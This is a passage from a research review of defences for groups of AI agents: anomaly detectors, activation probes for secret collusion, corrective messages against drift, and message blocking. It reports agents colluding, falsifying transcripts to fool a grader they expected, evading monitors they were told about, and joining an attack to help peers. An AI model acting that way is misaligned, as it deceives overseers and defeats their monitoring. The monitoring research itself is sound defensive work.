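Some messages look reasonable by themselves and stand out only when compared with what the other agents are writing. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that treats a conversation as a graph that grows with every round. Each agent's answer in each round is a point, with an arrow to every agent that reads it in the next round. The system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

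A neural network then compresses the whole graph into a shorter description and uses that to rebuild the latest round, including both the embeddings and the arrows. Its training minimises a combined error, α*L*<sub>att</sub> + (1 − α)*L*<sub>stru</sub>, where the first term measures mistakes in the embeddings, the second measures mistakes in the arrows, and α sets the balance between them. A further term penalises storing more detail than necessary. The network learns from earlier rounds of the same conversation, so it needs no labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. It can rebuild typical answers well, but an answer it rebuilds badly gets a high anomaly score. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score before the next round.

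Zhou and colleagues usually tested groups of four agents, on 100 questions from each of four collections. In one condition the agents made only their own mistakes. In the others, the researchers either planted an agent that argued for a wrong answer or altered messages in transit. The table gives the share of correct answers from GPT-4o groups with a planted agent. DyLAN, an existing method, chooses which agents take part as the discussion goes on. Inspector is a separate agent that reads each message and rewrites any that appear to contain a deliberate error.

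| Method | General knowledge | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate with no defence | 70.2% | 45.2% |
| Inspector | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| DyLAN | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% |

GUARDIAN did much better than no defence, but DyLAN achieved most of that improvement without looking for anomalies. GUARDIAN's advantage over DyLAN was larger in some other tests. When groups of agents running on the older GPT-3.5 made their own mistakes in mathematics, GUARDIAN scored 56.2% and DyLAN 40.8%.

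Zhou and colleagues also report detection rates of 67% to 95%. These measure how often the agent that GUARDIAN singled out was really at fault, with early rounds counting for more. They do not report how often GUARDIAN would remove an agent from a group where no agent was at fault, which an operator would need to know before running it on every conversation.

GUARDIAN is designed to detect wrong answers, whether or not someone planted them, and it treats anything unusual as suspect. This can fail badly when most of the group is at fault. If agents A, B and D agreed to close complaints unread, C would look unusual, and removing C would leave no agent to object. Likewise, if four copies of one model independently broke the same rule, none of them would look unusual.

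### Reading activations instead of text

Agents can sometimes hide their coordination from anyone who reads only their text. An operator who runs the models can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from these numbers.

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of tests for whether probes can detect secret collusion. In the training scenarios, a committee of four agents discusses a choice and votes. In half of the runs, some members have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The probe learns the direction *d* that best separates the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. An agent's score is *s* = *z* · *d*, which measures how far its activations *z* lie in that direction.

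Since an agent can't collude alone, the monitor combines the four scores. It might take the highest score, or subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are instead of using the scores. No method was best on every task.

Rose and colleagues mostly report AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen colluding run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also tried the probes on new tasks without retraining them. They compared activation methods with reading text in a card game where two of four players secretly cooperated. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they first saw examples. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding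 games. The best activation method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with each of the four models tested.

Results were much weaker on other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs with Llama 3.1 70B. A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss most colluding runs.

The probes also performed poorly when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues recreated the Stanford and Georgia Tech experiment in which agents approved each other's work without being able to check it. Three of their five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Reading the text would hardly have helped, since the agents mentioned their collusion in only 2 of 229 cases. By contrast, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, used conversations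 in which agents from the original experiment had colluded openly. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, while their probe scored 0.50. So the better signal depends on whether the agents talk about what they are doing, which varies by model.

Mohsin and Rahman also question what the NARCBench probes detect. In the training data, all of the colluding agents and none of the honest ones had been instructed to collude, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction alone. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained the way the NARCBench probes were could not distinguish the agents that refused from those that colluded (AUROC 0.46).

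They then compared several monitors on 1,000 attempts at collusion in committees of three to eight agents. They scored each conversation before the vote, while there was still time to intervene. After the vote, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option would have reached 0.99.

| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught, with 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
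| Probe from NARCBench | Activations | 7% |
| Word-count classifier | Messages | 20% |
| Best language model judge | Messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | Activations | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusing agents among the harmless examples | Activations | 86% |

The text monitors had little evidence to use, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote. The 86% result is also less impressive than it looks, because that probe relied mostly on the instruction in the context. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the probe could barely tell colluders from refusers, and its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe trained on free choices had to learn something about the decision itself, since all of those agents had read the same text, and it missed more than half of the attempts.

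In a group chat, every agent reads the same harmful message, so a probe that reacts to the presence of a harmful proposal might flag agent C for having read agent D's post, even though C went on handling complaints properly. Such a probe would be more useful for discovering that an agent has received instructions the operator cannot see, such as an attacker's.

Probes need access to the internals of every agent, which rules out closed models that a company rents from a developer. Their thresholds also don't carry over well between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% false alarms in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

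### How far to trust a safeguard model

Monitors that can judge the meaning of a long conversation are usually language models, and they can share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) faced this problem in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the material.

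These analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading without questioning it, so the investigators worry that the summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. The analysis agents also made errors that took some time to notice, and changing their instructions helped only somewhat. This is the judgement of three people who worked closely with the system, and they did not measure how often these problems occurred. But a safeguard model has much the same job, since it also has to read long stretches of other agents' reasoning without accepting it uncritically.

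A safeguard model might also side with the agents deliberately. GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their analysis agents lying but could not rule it out, and they suspected that reading about colluding agents might make a model more inclined to collude. They also found that agents had joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This supports Anderson's advice to use a different model as the monitor, although it does not show that a safeguard model would cover for the agents it watches.

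There is only weak evidence that a monitor does better when it runs on a different model from the agents. The agents in Mohsin and Rahman's committees ran on Qwen3 14B. When the same model judged the conversations, it caught 10% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, while Mistral Small, from another developer, caught 25%. But Mistral Small is also larger, which may explain the difference, and both models had the same AUROC, 0.67.

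Agents that expect a monitor may try to get around it. Mohsin and Rahman told their agents that a monitor was reading both their messages and their internal states. The share of attempts that their probe caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Adjusting the probe's threshold recovered much of this loss. In the Hugging Face attack, agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and some worked on ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, but a safeguard model that works from records the agents can alter may be judging events that never happened. The operator needs to keep a copy of the messages that the agents cannot alter.

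An overly suspicious monitor can also do damage. In the GPT-4o groups that Zhou and colleagues tested, the Inspector cut the share of correct answers to general knowledge questions from 70.2% to 38.6%. Its instructions included a warning that the group might contain "vicious agents", which may have led it to mistake honest answers for deliberate errors and rewrite them. An operator can check for this in advance by running the safeguard model on conversations with nothing wrong in them and counting how often it flags a problem.

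## What a corrective message says and how often it is sent

Suppose the monitor has flagged D's post in the electricity company's chat, and the safeguard model is about to add a corrective message. The model could repeat the company's standing instructions or tell B exactly what to change in its next reply. It also has to choose when to send the message and how often to repeat it.

Most experiments on the content and frequency of corrective messages involve agents that forget a role or get a fact wrong. One comes closer to studying hostility by measuring whether agents gave more callous and manipulative answers after playing against a malicious agent.

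### The IBM experiment

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) had groups of three agents play games that set each player's interest against the group's. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The other games were chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, and the stag hunt, where cooperation gives the best outcome but only if the partner also cooperates.

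Each game had five rounds. In each round, the players posted one chat message of under 25 words and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent separately. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the rules also included a cash prize for the winner and shutdown for the player in last place.

Each player's character was set in its system prompt. The default prompt was "You are a competitive game player" and a request to follow the rules and the required format. The benevolent prompt also included a request to value honesty and the well-being of others. The malicious prompt had instructions to win "by any means necessary" and to lie if that helped. In some games all three players had the default prompt, and in others each player had a different one. The researchers ran more than 3,500 games with four models and measured changes only in the default player.

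Before and after each game, this player answered yes/no questions from a collection that Anthropic had published, which has 1,000 questions per trait. Chang and colleagues chose twelve traits. Six were pro-social, such as agreeableness, and two concerned attitudes to risk. The four anti-social ones were Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that the end justifies the means, and a willingness to manipulate people. The score for a trait is

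*y* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*r*<sub>i</sub>),

where *N* is the number of questions, *r*<sub>i</sub> is the answer to question *i*, and *f* is 1 if the answer fits the trait and 0 if it doesn't. A rise of 0.36 therefore means that the agent gave the trait's answer to 36 more questions in every hundred.

The researchers counted a trait as one of an agent's core traits if the agent scored above 0.85 on it before the game. These traits were mostly pro-social, since the models start out agreeable even with no such instruction in their system prompt.

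During games with one player of each kind, the software then inserted one of two messages just before the default player replied. The first only repeated the system prompt. The second repeated it and then told the agent that it adhered to one or more questionnaire statements that matched its core traits, for example that other people deserve kindness and respect. Chang and colleagues call the second method steering with implicit traits, because it states tendencies that the agent had before the game but that were not in its system prompt.

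### Repeated instructions made agents more Machiavellian

The table shows how much the default player's Machiavellianism score changed over a game with a benevolent and a malicious opponent when the software inserted the message before every reply.

| Model | No message | Repeated system prompt | Prompt plus trait statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
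| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Repeating the system prompt made three of the four models more Machiavellian than sending no message did. The other traits mostly followed the same pattern. Llama's agreeableness fell by 0.32 with no message, by 0.46 with the repeated prompt and by only 0.06 with the trait statements. Even with the trait statements, Llama's score rose by 0.20 for believing that the end justifies the means and by 0.15 for willingness to manipulate people by the end of the game.

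Without corrective messages, part of the change in Machiavellianism came from the other players. When all three players had the default prompt, Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance, so the malicious player probably caused most of its 0.36 rise in the mixed games. DeepSeek's rose by 0.14 even among default players, so the competition itself accounts for about half of its change. Qwen became less Machiavellian in both settings, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed in either. An operator whose agents run on a model like gpt-oss-120b might gain nothing from corrective messages of this kind.

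The trait statements reinforce whatever the agent was like at the start, even when that is undesirable. Risk-seeking was a core trait of Llama in about 95% of the games with an inserted message, so some of the statements it received probably endorsed taking risks. The researchers also scored each agent after it had read its system prompt, so if someone had written hostility into agent D's prompt, D's core traits could be hostile and the method would strengthen them. The company would have to take the statements from a healthy agent instead, or write them itself.

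### Sending the message less often

Chang and colleagues also tried inserting the message with a probability of 75%, 50% or 25% before each reply. A player replies twice per round, so a probability of 25% means two or three messages per game. The changes in Machiavellianism for the two models that had moved most were:

| Probability of a message | Llama, repeated prompt | Llama, trait statements | DeepSeek, repeated prompt | DeepSeek, trait statements |
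| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +0.45 | +0.04 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| 75% | +0.54 | +0.23 | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| 50% | +0.41 | +0.17 | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| 25% | +0.50 | +0.39 | +0.41 | +0.26 |

When sent before 25% of replies, the trait statements left both models about as Machiavellian as they were with no message (+0.36 for Llama and +0.25 for DeepSeek). Most of the benefit seems to depend on sending the message before nearly every reply.

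The rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers tried 75% and 25% only in the prisoner's dilemma and the other two probabilities in all three games. This may be why 50% looks slightly better than 75% for Llama. The 75% and 25% rows can be compared with each other. When the probability drops from 75% to 25%, Llama's increase goes from 0.23 to 0.39 and DeepSeek's from 0.10 to 0.26, so sending fewer messages does make the intervention less effective, at least in that game.

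Sending a corrective message before every reply is easy in a game where each player replies ten times. Among working agents that exchange thousands of messages, the corrective messages would take up a lot of the context and might interfere with the work. When Shekkizhar and colleagues refreshed their negotiating agents' roles every few turns, the conversations became disorderly.

### The repeated prompt called for competition

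Chang and colleagues conclude that repeating the system prompt is "insufficient and often harmful", which they explain by saying that the prompt leaves out much of what makes the agent well behaved. But the prompt also told the agent to be competitive. Inserting it before every reply repeated that instruction up to ten times, often just after another player had cheated the agent, so the wording itself could have caused the harm.

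Separating these explanations would require repeating a system prompt that asks for cooperation and seeing whether the repetition helps. The benevolent player had such a prompt, but the researchers did not report how its scores changed with repetition. They also never sent the trait statements without the competitive prompt before them, so the statements might work even better alone.

The effect of repeating the electricity company's instructions depends on what they emphasise. If the company instructs agents to clear complaints quickly, repeating this after D's post could make things worse, because D is proposing a way to do that. A message that quotes only the sentence about treating customers fairly would avoid this.

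### Questionnaire answers and conduct

The trait scores are based on the agent's answers rather than its play, and models' answers about themselves predict their behaviour poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the two in 25 models and found stark inconsistencies, even though its scenarios were derived from the questionnaire statements. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), the links between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour matched the expected human pattern 45% to 62% of the time, depending on the trait, which is close to chance. Some of this mismatch may come from using broad personality tests. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports can predict behaviour under some conditions, which may include asking narrower questions and measuring both in one session.

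Another weakness of the IBM design is that the trait statements came from the same collection as the test questions, and the agent answered those questions with the game still in its context. An agent that has just read ten times that it believes in kindness may say yes to a question about kindness simply because it is repeating what it read. This matters less for Machiavellianism, since the inserted statements were about other traits, but an agent could still infer from them which answers the questioner wanted.

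The only results on how the players behaved are win counts, and they don't match the questionnaire answers well. With gpt-oss-120b, the answers barely differed between the two messages, yet the default player won 41% of games with the repeated prompt and only 20% with the trait statements. Its play had probably changed in some way that the questions did not capture. With Llama, the answers differed greatly, but the malicious player won about 86% of games with either message. A kinder player may well lose more often to a cheat, so wins are a bad measure of decency. Chang and colleagues don't report how often the default player cooperated, which would have been a better measure.

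### Whether the system prompt loses its hold

A common explanation for agents drifting away from their instructions is attention decay. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token in the context a weight, and these attention weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

π = Σ α<sub>i</sub>,

where the sum covers the tokens of the system prompt and α<sub>i</sub> is the weight of token *i*. If this share shrinks as the conversation grows, the instructions may lose influence.

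The idea goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other with different system prompts. For example, one was told to always reply in French and the other to be joyful. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B was following its own prompt noticeably less and had begun to follow its partner's.

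Li and colleagues then tracked the attention share π in a smaller model of the same family over 12 conversations. They show one of the model's many attention heads, in which π stayed almost constant while the agent was writing and dropped sharply after each message from its partner. If attention had been diluted only by the growing length, π would have fallen steadily with every token. They point out that this shows only that drift and attention decay happen together.

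They also changed attention directly and found some evidence that it matters. Their method replaces π with π<sup>k</sup>, where *k* lies between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights of all other tokens to match. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.3. The method made the chatbot follow its prompt better but somewhat lowered its score on a knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt also helped, especially later in the conversation.

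The two experiments measured different things, which may be why this result seems to contradict IBM's. Li and colleagues measured whether the chatbot followed its prompt, and it did so more with repetition. Chang and colleagues measured whether the agent stayed kind, which its prompt did not mention. In both cases, repetition may have strengthened the prompt's effect.

For the same reason, attention decay is a weak explanation of the IBM results, although Chang and colleagues name it as a contributing factor. If the agents had paid less and less attention to a prompt telling them to compete, they should have become less competitive. Chang and colleagues did not measure attention, and the agents' conversations were short, averaging about 1,200 to 1,850 tokens.

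Other research also suggests that distance from the system prompt is not the main cause of drift. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language model agents filled the context with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. Agents strayed further from their goal as the number of examples increased, and those that had been most prone to drift were affected most. The report attributes drift to agents continuing the patterns in their context. This fits the Check Point finding that teammates' change of mind influenced an agent more than their arguments did.

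The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models' activations moved away from those of a typical helpful assistant. They moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, a difference that length alone would not produce.

Software for coding agents often shortens a long context by replacing the older part with a summary. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations and found that this didn't reliably reverse the drift either. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

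The effect of a corrective message depends on why the agents drift. If they drift because their instructions are far back in the context, repeating the instructions at the end should be enough. If they drift because they are imitating the messages around them, D's post and B's agreement will still influence C after the correction arrives, and the correction has to outweigh that influence.

### General reminders and specific corrections

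The clearest comparison of what a corrective message should say comes from *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in which agents played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Over a long conversation, such agents show fewer and fewer of the symptoms they are meant to portray. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

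The experiment compared several inserted messages. One was a general reminder to the agent to remember the character in its system prompt. Another repeated that character's full description. A separate model wrote the third kind after reading the latest four turns and the judges' ratings, using two to four sentences to tell the agent what to do differently in its next reply. The table shows how much each message slowed the decline, measured from the point where messages could first have an effect.

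| Message | Average score at start and end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | |
| General reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Whole description, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific correction, when ratings had shifted | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

The specific correction worked far better, but the comparison favours it because the model that wrote it could see ratings on the same scale used to decide the result, and so could write towards what the judges were rating. Leins and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. Nothing they tried stopped the decline completely.

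The experiment also tested whether it helps to wait until an agent has drifted. Sending the general reminder or the whole description only when the score had moved by more than about 4.3 points was no better overall than sending it on a fixed schedule. The monitor was useful here for choosing the content of a message but not its timing. Waiting for measured drift means that some drift occurs before the message is sent. The trigger was also so sensitive that these agents typically received four or five messages, compared with three on the schedule.

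The effect of each message also wore off quickly. In four-turn stretches that began with a repeat of the whole description, the score rose by 0.8 points on average, while in stretches without a message it fell by 5.2. Some of this difference comes from the design. The software deleted every message after the agent's next reply, and the stretches without a message include the first one, when the decline was steep anyway. Sending five messages instead of three helped slightly.

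These agents were losing a character contrary to their normal manner, while a group that turns hostile is losing its normal manner. Despite this difference, the comparison suggests that a safeguard model should avoid general appeals. It could instead tell B that B closed two complaints without reading them and should reopen both next.

In a group, it also helps to know which message is causing the harm. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a method for finding which shared messages sustain a decision, then retests the deciding agents to see whether interrupting those messages changes what they do. In conversations the agents produced by themselves, the most common mechanism was agents copying one another. A correction that answers only D's original post might therefore do little if C is following B.

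### Correcting before a decision hardens

A correction seems to work best before an agent has settled on what to do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning, inserted one sentence in favour of its second-choice action, and checked which action it would take if it had to act at once. The sentence changed the model's choice every time if the model had given the action it eventually took a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was above 95%. The sentence also had less effect later in the reasoning. Controls with neutral and supportive sentences indicate that the sentence's content caused the change, not the mere addition of text.

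The inserted sentence was part of the model's own reasoning, which an agent may trust more than a message from someone else. An operator who controls the agents' software could also insert text there, but an outsider posting in a chat could not.

Agents can also correct one another early if the software lets them interrupt. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) built such a system for three agents discussing multiple-choice questions. The speaker writes a full answer, but the others see it one sentence at a time. After each sentence, every listener chooses whether to keep listening or interrupt, and rates its urgency from 0 to 9. The most urgent interrupter speaks next, and the software discards the rest of the previous speaker's answer. If nobody wants to speak, the turn stays silent. The debate ends after 500 tokens of public text, and the majority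 answer becomes the group's answer.

Every debate began with a mix of right and wrong answers. The comparison systems showed each answer in full, and the agents spoke either in a fixed order or in order of urgency.

| System | Correct, starting with two of three agents wrong | Correct, starting with one of three agents wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent speaks next | 43.7% | 73.8% |
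| Interruptions allowed | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The fixed speaking order is a weak comparison because a wrong agent always spoke first. The gain of 5 to 6 points over the urgency system is better evidence.

When two agents started out wrong, 15.2% of interruptions led a listener from a wrong answer to the right one, and 7.1% did the reverse. Mistaken agents could interrupt too, which is one reason adding a corrective agent to a group can backfire. Interruptions by agents with the right answer succeeded most often between about 50 and 200 tokens into the debate. Between 300 and 350 tokens, interruptions by mistaken agents succeeded more often than those by agents with the right answer.

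Interrupting may not be what helped. In the same system, answers that speakers finished without interruption improved a listener's answer in 14.3% of cases and worsened it in 6.5%, almost the same as for interruptions. The gain may come from keeping long wrong explanations out of the shared context, either because an interruption cut them off or because the sentence-by-sentence format kept them short. Kimura and colleagues did not test these separately, and they used only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions also had a known right answer, but whether to close complaints unread is a question about what the agents ought to do, and an agent that disagrees with D can't settle it by pointing out a factual error.

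### Conversations that return to the same ground

Even a well-timed message may have only a brief effect if the agents soon return to their earlier conversation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside news. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said stayed close to where it began. The researchers measured the change as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each ten-round stretch and the first, so 0 means no change in meaning. In the second half of the 1,000-round conversations, the average was only 0.19. Discussions among people on Reddit ranged more widely than conversations between models on the same topics.

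Kong and colleagues tried thirteen ways of broadening the conversations. They made the models' choice of words more random, removed their memory, mixed models from different developers, and weakened the models' tendency to agree. None of these reliably worked. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ more from each other, but only because the agents in each one ended up repeating different nonsense.

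Two of the attempts resemble corrective messages. In one, the system prompt told the agents to treat everything in their memory as a blacklist and to choose a new direction that differed in at least three ways, such as topic and setting. This did not consistently broaden the conversations across models. In the other, the software added unrelated passages of text to the prompts every 30 rounds. The conversations left their narrow range for a while, then returned to it.

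This suggests that one inserted message may not redirect a long conversation, but the experiment did not test whether a message can correct harmful behaviour. A group can be narrow and still polite, and the inserted passages did not ask the agents to do anything. Kong and colleagues ran most conditions only three times per model and tested the inserted passages only with GPT-4-mini, so they could have missed a modest effect. A single model talking to itself settled down in the same way, so the agents' influence on one another can't be the whole cause. The electricity company's agents would also keep receiving new material from customers.

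Another disadvantage of the inserted passages was that the software added them to the prompt without storing them in the agents' memory. A corrective message in a group chat, by contrast, can stay in the members' contexts, where they read it again before each reply.

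## Blocking, rewriting and replacing

Everything else in an agent's context, including harmful messages, can weaken the effect of a corrective message. An operator who controls the channel between the agents can instead withhold a harmful message, change its text, or replace the agent that keeps writing such messages. Each of these interventions can also remove information that another agent needs.

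### What a single message changes

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a message matters by saving the conversation just before the last step and then changing only that message. Two specialist agents and a coordinator discussed an office task, such as making a payment or changing someone's account access, and the coordinator wrote a recommendation. A fourth agent, the executor, then received either the real recommendation, neutral text in the same format, or nothing. Running the whole team again with communication switched off would not have isolated the message's effect, because the agents would also have written different things in the second run.

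The executor chose once between three actions: check that the conditions for the task were met and then do it, do it without checking, or do nothing. The software carried out that choice in two versions of the task that differed in one fact, such as whether someone had approved the payment. Making the payment without approval counted as a violation. Fixed rules scored the outcome, so no language model had to judge it.

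Withholding every message from the executor prevented nearly all violations, but it also stopped a large share of the legitimate work. In 960 comparisons with four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the executor broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real recommendation, 5.0% with neutral text and 1.0% with no message. When the approval was in place, it completed 96.5% of tasks with the recommendation, 65.9% with neutral text and 55.9% with no message.

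The model, tools, task and earlier discussion were identical in each comparison, so the message must account for the average difference. Comparing whole runs cannot isolate the message's effect, because other things differ too. Zhu also tested a single agent that worked through each task in four passes. It broke the rules in 0.7% of cases and completed 93.2% of the legitimate tasks. Working alone could explain this result, but so could having all the information in one context or receiving no recommendation from a colleague. When Zhu reran exactly the same text, the executor's choice changed in 7.3% of cases, so a single pair of runs would be weak evidence.

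A follow-up with 959 saved conversations tried more ways of changing the message:

| What the executor received | Violations |
| --- | --- |
| The original recommendation | 22.7% |
| The same text under a different sender's name | 22.2% |
| Neutral text with the same number of words | 6.3% |
| A masked message | 4.2% |
| The original, delivered after the decision | 1.7% |

The content of the message affected the executor's behaviour far more than the sender's name, which made almost no difference. In the 219 conversations where the coordinator had recommended acting straight away, the executor broke the rules 218 times after reading that advice and 21 times when it read neutral text instead. In another 713, the coordinator had recommended checking first, and the executor never broke the rules after reading that advice but did so 39 times when neutral text replaced it. Replacing every message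 would therefore have left 60 violations across these two groups, compared with 21 if only the advice to act straight away had been replaced. Late delivery is useful as a check on the method but would not work as a defence, because the agent would already have acted when the advice arrived.

Zhu also tried leaving the messages alone and changing how the executor treated them. Telling the executor to regard colleagues' recommendations as evidence without authority reduced violations by 9.4 percentage points, but it reduced legitimate success by 17.7 points. That is a loss of about two points of legitimate success for each point of violations prevented, roughly the same ratio as withholding all messages. Telling the executor to check the conditions before acting sacrificed less legitimate success, reducing it and violations by 8.9 points each.

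In twelve further tasks, only the other agents knew where to look up whether the conditions were met. Withholding their message reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 88.7% to 14.6% and raised violations from zero to 10%. Zhu designed the tasks to depend on that information, so the results show that blocking can make a group less safe, but not how often it does. All the tasks were artificial, and each ended after one action, so the experiment could not measure how a blocked message would have affected the rest of a conversation.

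### Checking a message before delivery

Most of the benefit comes from stopping the right messages, so an operator needs a way to choose them. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how a message would affect the whole group and decides whether to deliver it.

SAIGuard first turns each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into a list of numbers and adds the new message to the recipient's list. A neural network then passes these numbers along the links between the agents. Each layer stands for roughly one round of conversation, so two layers estimate the effect on the recipient's neighbours and on their neighbours, without running any of the agents' language models. As in GUARDIAN, a second network tries to rebuild the resulting numbers, and large errors are treated as suspicious. SAIGuard trains this second network only on harmless conversations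 and has it rebuild the numbers for the whole group as well as for each agent.

The system flags the message if an error exceeds

τ = *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where *m* is the median error in harmless conversations and MAD is the median distance of those errors from *m*. Using medians keeps a few odd conversations from distorting the threshold. SAIGuard checks the group as well as each agent because small changes can add up. In a trial with six agents, an attack on one of them changed the numbers for any single agent by at most 3%, but the combined numbers for the group by 52%.

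SAIGuard's next step depends on where the message came from. It blocks harmful text that arrives from outside the group. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards the message and asks the sender to write it again.

Shi and colleagues tested this on groups of eight agents running on GPT-4o-mini, with three attacks per group. The table shows averages over four arrangements of the agents. A task counts as correct if at least half of the agents got it right.

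| Attack | Attacks that succeeded, without and with SAIGuard | Tasks correct, without and with SAIGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts that mislead agents about mathematics | 19.3% → 8.5% | 84.6% → 88.0% |
| Instructions to misuse a tool | 54.1% → 9.6% | 40.2% → 88.2% |
| False material in an agent's memory | 51.2% → 3.4% | 52.7% → 94.3% |
| Messages altered in transit | 14.0% → 0% | 77.7% → 89.0% |

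The best competing method, XG-Guard, finds suspicious agents after they have answered and isolates them. It did almost as well as SAIGuard against misleading prompts (9.1%) but far worse against false memories (39.0%). Much of that gap probably arose because SAIGuard removed the planted text before the agents could act on it. The simulation seems to contribute less, since removing it lowered a combined score for catching harmful messages and avoiding false alarms only from 98.7 to 95.9 out of 100.

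All these accuracy figures come from groups under attack, so they show that the defence restored the agents' work but not how much it would disrupt a group that was working normally. SAIGuard might also withhold a good idea that never came up in its training conversations.

Asking the sender to rewrite a message works only if the sender is honest. In the electricity company's chat, D itself wrote the post about closing complaints unread, so asking D for a second version would probably produce the same proposal in different words. The company would have to block the post or have another model rewrite it.

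### Replacing the source and rewriting the replies

By the time a monitor reacts, other agents may already have adopted the harmful position. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes attack agents, which someone has set up to cause harm, from infected agents, which started with the right answer and changed to a wrong one after talking to the others. In the company's chat, D would be the source and B would have adopted the attitude from it.

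Dealing with the source alone leaves the infected agents free to continue. When the researchers defended a group only against its attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for false memories and 30% higher for misused tools than when they dealt with both attackers and infected agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent groups, that removing a source does not undo what has already reached memories, files or other agents.

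After each round, INFA-Guard uses each agent's latest reply, how that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of the agent's replies so far. A neural network combines these with the messages between agents to estimate two probabilities for each agent, one that it is an attacker and one that it is infected. The network learns from labelled examples of attackers and infected agents.

The system then uses the links between agents to correct its guesses. An agent can only be infected by agents it receives messages from, so an infected agent should have an attacker or another infected agent as a neighbour. If a supposedly infected agent has no such neighbour, INFA-Guard clears it, provided that it is more than two links from any known attacker and is not becoming more suspicious. Otherwise, INFA-Guard marks the agent's most suspicious neighbour as one it had missed.

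It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least likely to be an attacker, with the same model, role, memory and tools. It leaves infected agents in place, but a safeguard model rewrites their replies before the next round. The aim is for good messages to outnumber bad ones so that the infected agents recover. If a copy of A replaced D, it would have A's memory, so the company would need to give it the records of D's customers.

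The next table shows the share of agents that gave a wrong or malicious response after three rounds.

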